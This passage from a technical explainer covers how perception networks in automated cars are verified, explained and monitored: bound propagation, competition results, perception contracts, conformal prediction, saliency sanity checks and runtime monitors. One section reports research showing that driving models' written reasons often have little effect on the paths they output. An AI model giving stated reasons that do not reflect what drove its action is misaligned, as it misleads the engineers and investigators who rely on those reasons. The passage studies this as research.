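| *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| *y* | 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −0.1 | 0.5 − 0 + 0.2 = 0.7 |

The first two quantities cannot be negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lower limit for *y* is −0.1, and the method fails to prove that the network always reports the pedestrian.

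In fact it always does. Without the ReLUs the formula simplifies to *y* = 0.7 − 2*x*₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic didn't show this because it used *x*₁ = 0.4 in one step and *x*₁ = 0.6 in another, although *x*₁ can't be both. Its limits are always valid but often too wide, and in a deep network they tend to widen with every layer.

### Tighter bounds and splitting

A better method keeps each quantity as a formula in the inputs, so that *x*₁ cancels out. This gives the exact answer here, but it becomes harder when the input to a ReLU can be either negative or positive, because the function bends at zero. Verifiers then enclose the function between two straight lines. For an input *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) lies between *αz* and (*z* + 1)/2, for any *α* from 0 to 1. These bounds are not exact, since the upper line gives 0.5 at *z* = 0, where the true value is 0.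 The tool alpha-beta-CROWN adjusts the slopes *α* to make the final bound as tight as it can.

If the bound is still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, a method called branch and bound. For one neuron, it might treat *z* ≥ 0 and *z* ≤ 0 separately. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the slack for that neuron disappears. The "beta" part of the tool includes these conditions when it calculates the bounds.

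Splitting also lets plain interval arithmetic prove that *y* is above 0 in the toy network. Cutting the range of *x*₁ in half raises the lower limit from −0.1 to exactly 0, which is not quite enough. Cutting it into quarters raises the limit to 0.05 in every piece, which completes the proof. Halving the range of *x*₂ instead leaves the limit at −0.1 in one of the halves, so success depends heavily on the choice of split.

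The number of cases can double with every neuron that needs splitting, so 50 such neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on object detection in sonar images, notes that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. It calls verification of detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases with limited computing resources.

### What verifiers can solve

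An annual competition, VNN-COMP, runs verification tools on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that thirteen tools took part. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. These are its results on some of the image problems:

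| Network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, a photo classifier with 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photo classifier with 3.6 million parameters (TinyImageNet) | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector based on YOLOv2 | 66 | 0 | 6 |

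The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. The VGG16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, and the tools had about 20 minutes for each problem. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer set leaves out images that a basic method could already verify.

The traffic-sign result is the most relevant to driving. Two of these three networks classify over 95 per cent of German test signs correctly, but no tool proved any case. For 36 of the 45 problems, alpha-beta-CROWN found a way to alter the network's answer by changing each value by at most 15 brightness steps, and in some cases by much less.

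Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One network, trained for *ε* = 2/255, classified 83.5 per cent of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 benchmark correctly, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved that its classifications were correct and robust for 66.0 per cent of the photographs. For the same design trained for 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent.

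A proof can also be wrong because of errors in the program that produced it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while no other tool reported more than 123. ACT may have found a better method, but the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other problems, and the transformer set contains almost no known counterexamples that could expose a false proof. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes errors in the design and code of earlier certification tools. Rounding can also cause errors because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with limited precision.

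Vibecheck, the runner-up, incurred no penalties, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. A safety argument would be better if it did not depend on trusting any of these tools. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that can be checked separately.

### Proofs for object detectors

A detector has to find objects as well as classify them, so the property to be proved is more complicated. The detector in the competition processes images of only 52 by 52 pixels and replaces the main part of the original YOLOv2 with a much smaller network. The property requires at least one box to keep predicting the same object with enough confidence. As described, it doesn't limit how far that box may move.

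Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, address the box's position in *Verification for Object Detection*. Their example is a camera that locates the runway during a landing. An ordinary verifier first bounds each edge of the predicted box. Their method then calculates the lowest possible intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score that detector tests use.

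Suppose the true box is 10 by 10 pixels and each predicted edge is off by at most 1 pixel. The predicted box could be as small as 8 by 8, with an IoU of 64/100 = 0.64, or as large as 12 by 12, with an IoU of 100/144 = 0.69. Plain interval arithmetic combines the small box's overlap with the large box's area and gets 64/(100 + 144 − 64) = 0.36. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the proof would fail for the same reason as in the toy network. Cohen and colleagues show that the lowest IoU always occurs when every edge is at one end of its range, so the software only has to compare those extreme boxes. Comparing them here gives the true minimum of 0.64.

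They applied the method to 40 synthetic images of one airport in clear weather. Their network outputs exactly four box coordinates for every image, so it always reports a runway. A proof about this network can therefore show that the box stays in place, but it can't cover missed detections, which are the greater danger with pedestrians.

*LipSSD* (2026) concludes that formal verification doesn't yet work for large detection models and datasets. It mentions an alternative, median smoothing, which runs the detector on many noisy copies of each image and takes the median of the results. This gives guarantees for box positions and classes under small changes to the image, but only for the smoothed detector, not the original one.

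### The specification gap

Every proof so far starts from an existing image and covers only images almost identical to it. If a verifier proves that a detector finds a pedestrian in one photograph despite any change of up to 1/255 in pixel values, the proof doesn't cover the next photograph, in which she has taken another step. Such proofs also don't cover people in wheelchairs if the engineers chose no images of them.

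A robust network can also be wrong. A classifier that labels every image "empty road" never changes its answer, so it would pass any robustness check that compares its outputs only with each other. Comparing the outputs with the correct label avoids this problem, but someone has to supply that label for each starting image. If a verifier succeeds on 90 per cent of 10,000 test images, it has proved the property being checked for each of those 9,000 images. Any claim about future images is a statistical estimate that depends on how well the test images represent conditions on the road.

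Stronger proofs are possible when a network's inputs have a direct physical meaning. The competition includes ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid each other. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the aircraft's states, so engineers can write requirements for whole ranges of encounters. Of the 186 problems set for these networks, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47. Engineers can't write such requirements for camera images, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

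### Brightness, rotation and generated scenes

One way to narrow the gap is to prove robustness to changes that occur on the road, such as a change in brightness. The simplest model adds the same number *b* to every pixel value. A 256-by-256 colour image has 196,608 values, but the set of images produced by changing *b* varies in only one dimension, so a verifier can split it into small pieces much more easily. Cohen and colleagues tested brightness changes of up to 0.02, or about five of the 255 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 1. This was ten times the largest noise they tested.

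Such a proof covers every brightness change in the stated range for one starting image. It assumes that adding a constant models a change in light well, which is doubtful at dusk, when shadows lengthen and drivers switch on their headlights.

Rotation also has only one parameter, the angle, but pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) therefore bounds them with several straight line segments.

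The competition also includes problems in which the camera moves through an indoor scene. Alpha-beta-CROWN found proofs for 93 of 100 problems and counterexamples for 6. But the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second. Covering one metre would take about 50,000 proofs, for a single scene and a straight path.

A more ambitious approach puts an image generator in front of the network and verifies the two together. In another competition problem, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control its surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network then estimates the distance from the image. The property to be proved is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for every combination of the five inputs within small ranges. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved the property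 in 8 of 21 problems and found counterexamples in 12.

This property is closer to what a driver would want to know, because it concerns distance in metres. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which are at most 64 by 64 pixels. It doesn't cover a trailer with an unusual load if the generator can't produce an image of one.

### Perception contracts

Engineers can also start from how much perception error the vehicle can tolerate. Suppose a car at 50 km/h needs 16 metres to stop, and its controller brakes when perception reports an obstacle less than 25 metres away. If perception never overestimates the distance by more than 5 metres, the car starts braking with about 20 metres left and stops in time. If it overestimates by 10 metres, the car starts braking with about 15 metres left and hits the obstacle.

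A perception contract turns this into a formal condition. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a rule *M* that assigns to each true state *x* of the vehicle and its surroundings a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Let *R* be a set of safe states that the vehicle can always stay within if it knows its true state. The contract has two parts:

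- Correctness: from every state in *R*, the controller keeps the vehicle in *R* whichever estimate in *M*(*x*) it receives.
- Conformance: for every state in *R* and every environment in a stated set, perception's estimate lies in *M*(*x*).

Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of the controller and the vehicle. They usually have to check conformance with data, because nobody has an equation for how a foggy road appears in a camera image. Researchers have used such contracts to verify lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

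Miao and colleagues also use the contract to correct perception during driving. The car's true state is unknown, so their software finds all the states that could have produced the estimate and controls the car as if the riskiest one were true. In the example above, a reported distance of 28 metres could mean a true distance of 23, so the car would brake.

The corrected car provably stays in *R* for every starting state in *R* and every environment in the stated set. The proof assumes that perception conforms to the contract, that the controller is safe when perception is perfect, and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one.

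They tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that follows another vehicle and keeps its lane. The tests combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All 54 combinations were safe when the car received the true positions. When it relied on the networks YOLOv8n and LaneNet instead, only the nine clear-weather combinations were safe. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and journeys took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. Five of the six kinds of weather were deliberately extreme, so the 45 failures don't show how often such a system fails in ordinary driving.

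Miao and colleagues found that perception didn't conform to the contract in the 12 remaining failures, so these cases don't contradict the theorem. They had trained another neural network on about 5,000 examples to predict the possible states, and on new data its predictions included the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. The results also depended on the controller. With the same roads, weather and perception networks, the correction rescued all 15 unsafe cases with one controller but only 6 of 15 with another.

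### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing an error bound that holds with a stated probability, whereas the previous method did not fix the 91.2 per cent in advance. It treats the network as a black box, so the network's size doesn't matter. Two tools in Ladner and colleagues' competition, NNV and n2v, use conformal prediction to give probabilistic guarantees, and NNV's developers note that it scales better to large networks.

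Suppose a team wants a distance around each predicted pedestrian position that contains the true position 90 per cent of the time. It collects *n* calibration encounters that it didn't use for training, measures the position error in each and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a permitted failure probability *δ*, the bound *q* is the error at position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 encounters and *δ* = 0.1, the team takes the 90th smallest error. If that is 1.4 metres, it draws a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around each new prediction. The guarantee is

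probability that the new error is at most *q* ≥ 1 − *δ*

The guarantee holds because, if the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee applies to any finite number of encounters and any shape of error distribution, but a small *δ* needs many encounters. The position in the formula can't exceed *n*, so a finite bound at *δ* = 0.001 requires at least 999 encounters.

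The main assumption is exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new encounters wouldn't change their joint probabilities. Successive images of the same pedestrian don't meet this assumption, so the team calibrates on encounters. The team should also count a complete miss as an infinite error. If the detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians completely, no finite circle can achieve 99 per cent coverage, however accurate the other predictions are.

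The guarantee is also an average, over both the new encounter and the choice of calibration encounters. With 99 calibration encounters, the coverage of a particular bound is typically between 87 and 93 per cent. More seriously, the average can hide a dangerous group of encounters. Suppose 90 per cent of encounters happen by day, and the circle contains the pedestrian in 98 per cent of daytime encounters but only 18 per cent of those at night. The overall figure is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90 per cent, so the guarantee still holds.

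If the car then moves to a service where half the encounters happen at night, the figure falls to 58 per cent, although neither the network nor the bound has changed. The original guarantee no longer applies because of this distribution shift. The team can calibrate separately for day and night, but it then needs enough encounters in each group, and it still can't calibrate for conditions it hasn't thought of or recorded.

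### Probabilities for the whole control loop

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) deals with distribution shift by measuring how well the model behind a proof fits a new environment. The model is like the Markov chain for the warehouse vehicle, but it has a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single value, and it also includes the actions the controller can take.

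A simplified example shows the three steps. Suppose a perception system misses the pedestrian in 12 of 300 encounters. The 95 per cent confidence range for the miss rate is then roughly 2 to 7 per cent. If one miss in ten leads to a collision, and nothing else causes one, the worst case in this range is 0.7 collisions per 100 encounters. For systems with many states and decisions, software called a model checker does the second step, calculating the worst case.

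The third step is to check whether the range still holds under other conditions. Suppose the system misses 9 of 100 pedestrians in fog. If the assessor initially considers all miss rates equally likely, the probability that the rate in fog lies between 2 and 7 per cent is only about 17 per cent. This gives a nested guarantee that, with 17 per cent confidence, the collision rate in fog is at most 0.7 per cent. Nobody should rely on such a guarantee, but the low confidence makes the problem visible. With 4 misses in 100, the confidence would be about 79 per cent.

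In this example, a miss rate below 2 per cent would also count as outside the range, even though it would be safer. Low confidence therefore shows that the environment is different, but not always that it is more dangerous.

The guarantee covers the runs the system would produce in one environment, weighted by how likely they are. It assumes that the recorded runs are independent and that engineers know exactly how the controller and the vehicle behave. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic waypoint-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a weak car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. That car's state has only two numbers, its position and speed, while a busy junction needs several for every road user. The third step also requires recordings from the new environment that include the true states. To calculate any confidence for driving in fog, a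 developer therefore first has to collect data in fog, using a reference more reliable than the car's own perception.

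## Do explanations show whether a network works for the right reasons?

Proofs and statistical bounds can limit how wrong a network's output may be, but they don't show why the network produced it. This matters because a network can pass its tests by relying on something that tends to accompany the right answer, as the bear classifier relied on snow. Explainable AI is a group of methods for finding out what an output depended on. Engineers hope to use these methods in place of code review, to expose shortcuts like the snow, to choose new tests, and to work out after a crash why the car didn't brake.

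### Which parts of the image mattered?

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced an output. Suppose a detector's pedestrian score depends on only two regions, the person (*x*₁) and the stripes of a zebra crossing (*x*₂). Each value is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is covered:

score = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.7*x*₂

The gradient method calculates how fast the detector's score changes with each input, which gives 0.2 for the person and 0.7 for the stripes. Occlusion covers one region at a time and measures how far the score drops. Covering the person lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, and covering the stripes instead lowers it to 0.2. Both methods show that the detector relies mainly on the stripes, so testers should try it on people crossing where there are no stripes.

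Both can also fail. If the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ but can't exceed 1, either region alone is enough for the full score. When both are visible, the gradients are zero and covering one region changes nothing, so neither region seems to matter. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by fading the image in from a blank baseline *b*. The contribution of each input is

(*x* − *b*) × average gradient between *b* and *x*

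Here the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second, so each region gets 0.5. But the credit each region gets depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, *x* − *b* is zero for every black pixel, so a pedestrian's black coat gets no credit even if the detector relied on it.

### Concepts and simpler models

A map shows where in an image the network responded, but not which feature it responded to. Concept-based analysis tests whether a direction among the network's internal values stands for something like "leg" or "wheel". Testers run the network on images with and without legs, record one layer's outputs, and fit a boundary between the two groups. The direction that crosses the boundary stands for "leg". They then shift a pedestrian image's values slightly in that direction and check whether the pedestrian score rises.

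Testers can check whether a network uses legs to recognise pedestrians by shifting its internal activations slightly in a direction that separates images of legs from other images, then seeing whether the pedestrian score rises. If the score rises for 95 of 100 pedestrians, but for only about half of them when the direction comes from randomly chosen groups of images, the network probably uses legs or something that usually appears with them, such as shoes. Testers can check only the concepts they think of.

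Engineers can also try to explain a network with a surrogate, a simple model such as a decision tree that they fit to imitate it. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, object that a simple model can only approximate a complex one. If a tree agrees with the network on 97 per cent of images, the dangerous errors may be in the other 3 per cent.

### Readable rules for unreliable conditions

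Salvi and colleagues instead learn rules for when a detector is likely to be wrong. They ran the detector YOLOv5x6 on street images from the public dataset BDD100K, using 6,127 images to learn the rules and 2,626 to check them. They described each image by its weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast and similar properties, and recorded whether the detector made an error.

The software then grouped similar conditions around typical examples. The groups are "fuzzy", which means that an image can belong to one partly. For an image at distance *d* from the typical example, the degree of membership is

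1 / (1 + *d*²/*σ*²)

where *σ* measures how spread out the group is. This produced ten groups with one rule each, and two of the rules mark conditions as unreliable. One covers dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights, and the other covers certain overcast city streets by day. An engineer can read these rules and exclude the conditions from the ODD.

The rules are readable, but the results are much less encouraging. For the eight groups that remain, the safety calculation still uses a miss rate of 23 per cent. If there is a stopped car every 500 metres and every miss counts as a crash, the resulting bound allows a crash about every 2.2 kilometres. This is very pessimistic, because the tracker would keep tracking a car through several misses, but a bound this loose can't support a safety claim.

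Salvi and colleagues also used the rules to raise alarms. Their abstract reports a larger gain in safety than other monitors achieved, but their tables show the opposite. The rules caught errors in 1.75 per cent of the images and missed them in about 40 per cent, whereas random alarms caught errors in 20 per cent. The rules caught none of the misses classed as hazardous, although there were only about 11 of these. In the test on hazardous misses, the rules had a lower rate of false alarms than random alarms did, 3 per cent against 43 per cent, but a monitor can easily achieve that by rarely raising an alarm.

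A readable condition also isn't necessarily the cause of the errors. The Lamarr Institute's *An Approach to Granular Testing of Deep Neural Networks* notes that poor results for one attribute may come from several attributes acting together, such as location, contrast and occlusion.

### Attention maps as a warning signal

Software can also use saliency maps to predict failures. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the errors of PilotNet, a network that steers from camera images. The predictor did better with PilotNet's saliency maps as input than with the camera images.

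A later tool, ThirdEye, needs no examples of failures. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that ThirdEye turns each attention map into a suspiciousness score. One version averages the map's pixels. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, and treats a badly rebuilt map as suspicious. Computing the maps while driving takes so much processing that it is doubtful they can be used as a monitor.

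These predictors need only a statistical link between unusual maps and failures, so a map can be a useful warning even if it misleads a person about the cause. *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which builds attention maps into a driving network, includes examples where the map gives too little weight to important cues. The paper does not establish whether the network ignored those cues or used them without the map showing it, which a tester would need to know.

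### Does the map depend on the network?

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing the weights of image classifiers, which are the numbers set by training, with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input.

| Method | What it calculates | Effect of random weights |
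|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How the score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | How the score changes with the outputs of the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Gradients, with negative values removed at each ReLU | Map hardly changes |

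The methods in the last row produced maps much like those of an edge detector, a simple, untrained filter that draws outlines. An engineer could see a neat outline of a pedestrian and conclude that the network had learned what people look like, even though a network with random weights would give the same picture.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Integrated gradients still showed the shape of a handwritten digit, because the method multiplies gradients by the pixel values, which leaves the image visible in the explanation.

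*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) improved on earlier methods by modifying gradient × input so that its maps lose much of the object's structure when the network's weights are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified produce different maps when the weights are randomised. The network's design still has some influence on the maps. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a completely randomised network scored slightly better than random maps on a test that deletes the highlighted pixels.

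Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some of the 2018 failures may come from the test images rather than the methods. For example, if an image contains one digit on a black background, a map can highlight little besides the digit, whatever the network has learned.

Street scenes contain many objects, so checks on detectors are more relevant here. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods on three detectors and found that the result depended more on the detector than on the method. Guided Backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN, where random weights produced a checkerboard pattern, but well on EfficientDet-D0. The method removes negative gradients at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so there it works like the plain gradient. The scores come from inspecting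 15 detections by eye, but they suggest that a team should repeat the check on its own network. Passing is necessary but not sufficient, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out. A map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Do driving models act on the reasons they give?

Some end-to-end models write a reason, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path. The model might have output the same path whatever it wrote, although a written reason seems easier to check than a coloured map.

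Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text and leaving the camera images alone. They measured how far the path moved on average, then subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. These are the results for three models on one set of driving scenes:

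| | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path shift when the text states a wrong decision | 0.26 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Path shift when the text is deleted | 0.67 m | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Path shift when the cameras are blank | 2.58 m | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |
| Path ends on the side the text states | 66 of 74 | 59 of 121 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text usually matches its path, but changing the decision in the text moves the path only a tenth as far as blanking the cameras does. The text and the path probably agree because both come from the same images and driving instructions, not because the path follows the text. A tester who checked only whether they agree would miss how little the text affects the path.

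Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to what its text states, but its path ends on the stated side no more often than chance. The measure may partly explain this, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started. Blanking the cameras is also a drastic change, so a fifth of its effect isn't negligible. On a fourth model, ORION, stating a wrong decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

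Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove the object each model had named as important. The new text no longer mentioned the object, but the path didn't always follow that text.

Other studies support the same conclusion, with weaker evidence. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning hardly changed planning scores, while removing data about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models which objects influenced the car's behaviour. They found almost no correlation (−0.1) between the share of correct answers and the error in the predicted path, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. They also gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene and its path didn't change, but the shifts in the table show that this doesn't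 hold in general.

Developers can train models to write more consistent reasons. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first compared 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The paths had often improved even where the reasoning had not. They then rewarded a model for reasons that fit the image, each other and the path. This model responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare, artificially edited scenes. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can write consistent reasons and still compute its path without using them.

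### Making the reason count

A developer can avoid this problem by giving the stated facts a fixed effect on the path. In *Seeing Is Not Steering*, Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) had a language model list facts about a scene, such as a red light or the free distance ahead. They found no detectable benefit from feeding these facts to two learned components. They then wrote a rule that rejects any path contradicting a fact, such as one that crosses the stop line at a red light. An engineer can trace each rejection to the fact that caused it.

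On a set of difficult scenes, the rule raised the driving score by 2.4 points out of 100. To check that the facts were responsible, Jain and colleagues also changed the path in the same scenes without using any facts. The rule did 2.0 points better than this, but the difference could be due to chance. With exact facts from maps and labels, the advantage was 3.6 points and statistically clear, so wrong facts probably account for part of the shortfall. The language model's reasons did affect the car, but some were false. It overlooked about a third of the red lights in real images.

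### What a confirmed shortcut proves

Explanations are most useful for suggesting tests. If a map suggests that a detector relies on the stripes of zebra crossings to find people, testers can remove the stripes from the images and leave the people in place. If the detector then misses those people, the testers have found a real fault, even if the map was inaccurate in other ways. The fault is good evidence against releasing the detector for any ODD where people cross the road away from zebra crossings.

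Experiments like those of Adebayo and Manalu test the explanations themselves, so they do not measure how often explanations lead engineers to such faults. To measure this, researchers could plant known shortcuts in several detectors and give two teams the same time to find them, one with saliency maps and one with only images and scores.

Crash investigators can run a similar experiment on a single event by replaying the recorded images through the same version of the network and changing one thing at a time. If the detector finds the pedestrian once they remove the glare, they have good evidence that glare contributed to the miss. This replay requires the developer to keep the sensor data and the exact network version. A logged explanation such as "slowing for a pedestrian" is a poor substitute for those records, since the model may not have acted on that reason.

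Explanations provide much weaker evidence in a network's favour. Suppose 1,000 maps all highlight the pedestrian and not the background. If every map is accurate and the images are a random sample, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the network relies on the background in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar images, but this limit doesn't apply to different kinds of images. A reason that looks right can also fail in some cases. A detector that recognises people by their walking legs would produce convincing maps for everyone on foot, but might miss someone in a wheelchair.

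Explanations of a network's output can't replace code review, because each one usually covers a single image. A braking rule in written software applies to every input, so a reviewer who reads it learns what the car will do in situations nobody has tested. Utesch, Brandies and colleagues conclude in *Towards behaviour based testing to understand the black box of autonomous cars* that explanation methods show what influenced a decision or add to the list of known cases, but don't predict whether the network can handle a whole type of situation.

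## Can a monitor catch perception errors while the car is driving?

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks the system during driving and, if it finds a problem, raises an alarm or triggers a safe reaction. Unlike a test, it also runs in situations nobody anticipated. But it has no labels to check the detector's output against, such as a list of the people who are actually there.

Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) conclude in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor can't detect a missed or misclassified object directly. It has to rely on indirect signs, each of which misses some kinds of error.

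| Sign of an error | Example | Error that leaves no such sign |
|---|---|---|
| The network is uncertain | The top class scores only 0.4 | The network is confidently wrong |
| The input is unfamiliar | Neurons respond in a pattern that never occurred in training | The network misreads an ordinary street |
| Sensors disagree | Lidar finds a pedestrian, the camera doesn't | Both miss her |
| Outputs are inconsistent over time | A pedestrian vanishes in the middle of the road | The detector never found her |
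| Outputs are physically implausible | A parked car jumps 5 metres in a tenth of a second | A wrong position that changes smoothly |

### Uncertain outputs and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier usually ends with the softmax function, which turns a raw score *x* for each class into a number between 0 and 1:

e^*x* / sum of e^*x* over all classes

The value a network gives its answer can be much higher than the probability that the answer is right. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, then gave one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. Although no digit was a correct answer, the network gave some digit a value above 0.95 for about 4,000 of the pictures.

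One remedy, temperature scaling, divides the raw scores by a constant *T* before applying softmax. Suppose a familiar image has raw scores of 12, 0 and 0 for three classes, and an unfamiliar one has 4, 0 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the top class 1.00 for the familiar image and 0.96 for the unfamiliar one. With *T* = 3 the values are 0.96 and 0.65, and the wider gap makes it easier to set a threshold between them. In the digit experiment, Cheng and colleagues could filter out much of the clothing this way and still accept the digits. But an unusual pedestrian differs far less from a usual one than a shirt does from a digit. And if a detector draws no box around a pedestrian, the monitor has no score to check.

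Other monitors check the neurons inside the network. They can raise an alarm when the neurons' outputs are too far from those in training, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance, which surprise adequacy also uses to pick images for labelling. A simpler method records only which neurons are on or off. In the four-neuron toy network from the discussion of coverage, with a threshold of 0, an empty road gave the pattern on-on-off-off, while a parked car and a pedestrian both gave on-on-on-off. A new image that gives off-off-on-on differs from both patterns in at least three places, so the monitor raises an alarm. Engineers can let it ignore a difference in one place to reduce false alarms.

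In the toy network, the parked car and the pedestrian have the same pattern, so the monitor would give no warning if the network mistook one for the other. Real layers have far more neurons, but a familiar pattern still doesn't prove that the answer is right. Engineers also have to rebuild the monitor whenever they retrain the network. The monitors based on fuzzy rules and attention maps, described earlier, are also meant to detect unreliable conditions.

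### Comparing two sensors

A monitor can compare sensors without access to the inside of a network. In *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) built a monitor that compares the object lists from a camera and a lidar unit. It considers only objects in a zone around the vehicle, which changes with the vehicle's speed and steering. It raises an alarm if the two lists differ too much on an object's class, size or distance.

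The monitor was tested on a stationary one-eighth-scale model car in three laboratory scenes. When only the lidar unit detected a wooden dummy, the monitor raised an alarm if the dummy stood inside the zone but not if it stood outside. When both sensors detected a traffic light, the monitor raised no alarm. These tests show that the software works as intended, but not how many errors it would catch in traffic.

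The monitor raises no alarm when both sensors miss a pedestrian, because it treats two empty lists as consistent. If each sensor independently missed one pedestrian in 100, both would miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If the lidar also missed half of the people the camera missed, the rate would be once in 200. The two systems on the model car were not fully independent, because both used the same type of detection network and the lidar unit supplied the distances.

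### Rules about change over time

A monitor can also compare a detector's output with its own earlier output. Engineers write the rules for this in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "previously" and "until". Ordinary temporal logics follow a fixed number of signals, but the number of road users changes from image to image. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for a logic that can refer to every object in an image and compare objects between images.

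In such a logic, "a tracked pedestrian does not vanish in open view" could become:

for every object in the previous image: if its confidence was above 0.8, and it was neither near the image's edge nor about to be hidden, then the same object is in the current image with confidence above 0.7

As worded, the published rule instead requires that an object detected in the current image with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges, was also detected in the previous image. Suppose the detector finds a pedestrian in images 1 and 2, misses her in images 3 to 12 and finds her again in image 13. The published rule raises an alarm only at image 13, after the miss has ended, while the version above raises one at image 3. The published rule also has no condition for hidden objects, so a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van would trigger an alarm even though the detector was right.

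In practice, even the reversed rule has to cover more than one previous image. At image 4 the pedestrian is missing from the previous image too, so the rule no longer applies to her and the alarm stops.

Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their rule in the CARLA simulator, along with a second rule that an object's boxes in successive images must overlap by at least 30 per cent. The scenes included a cyclist crossing a dark road and a partly hidden pedestrian. With ten objects, each check took about half a millisecond, which is fast enough for a car. The researchers don't report how many perception errors the rules caught.

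### Finding the faulty module

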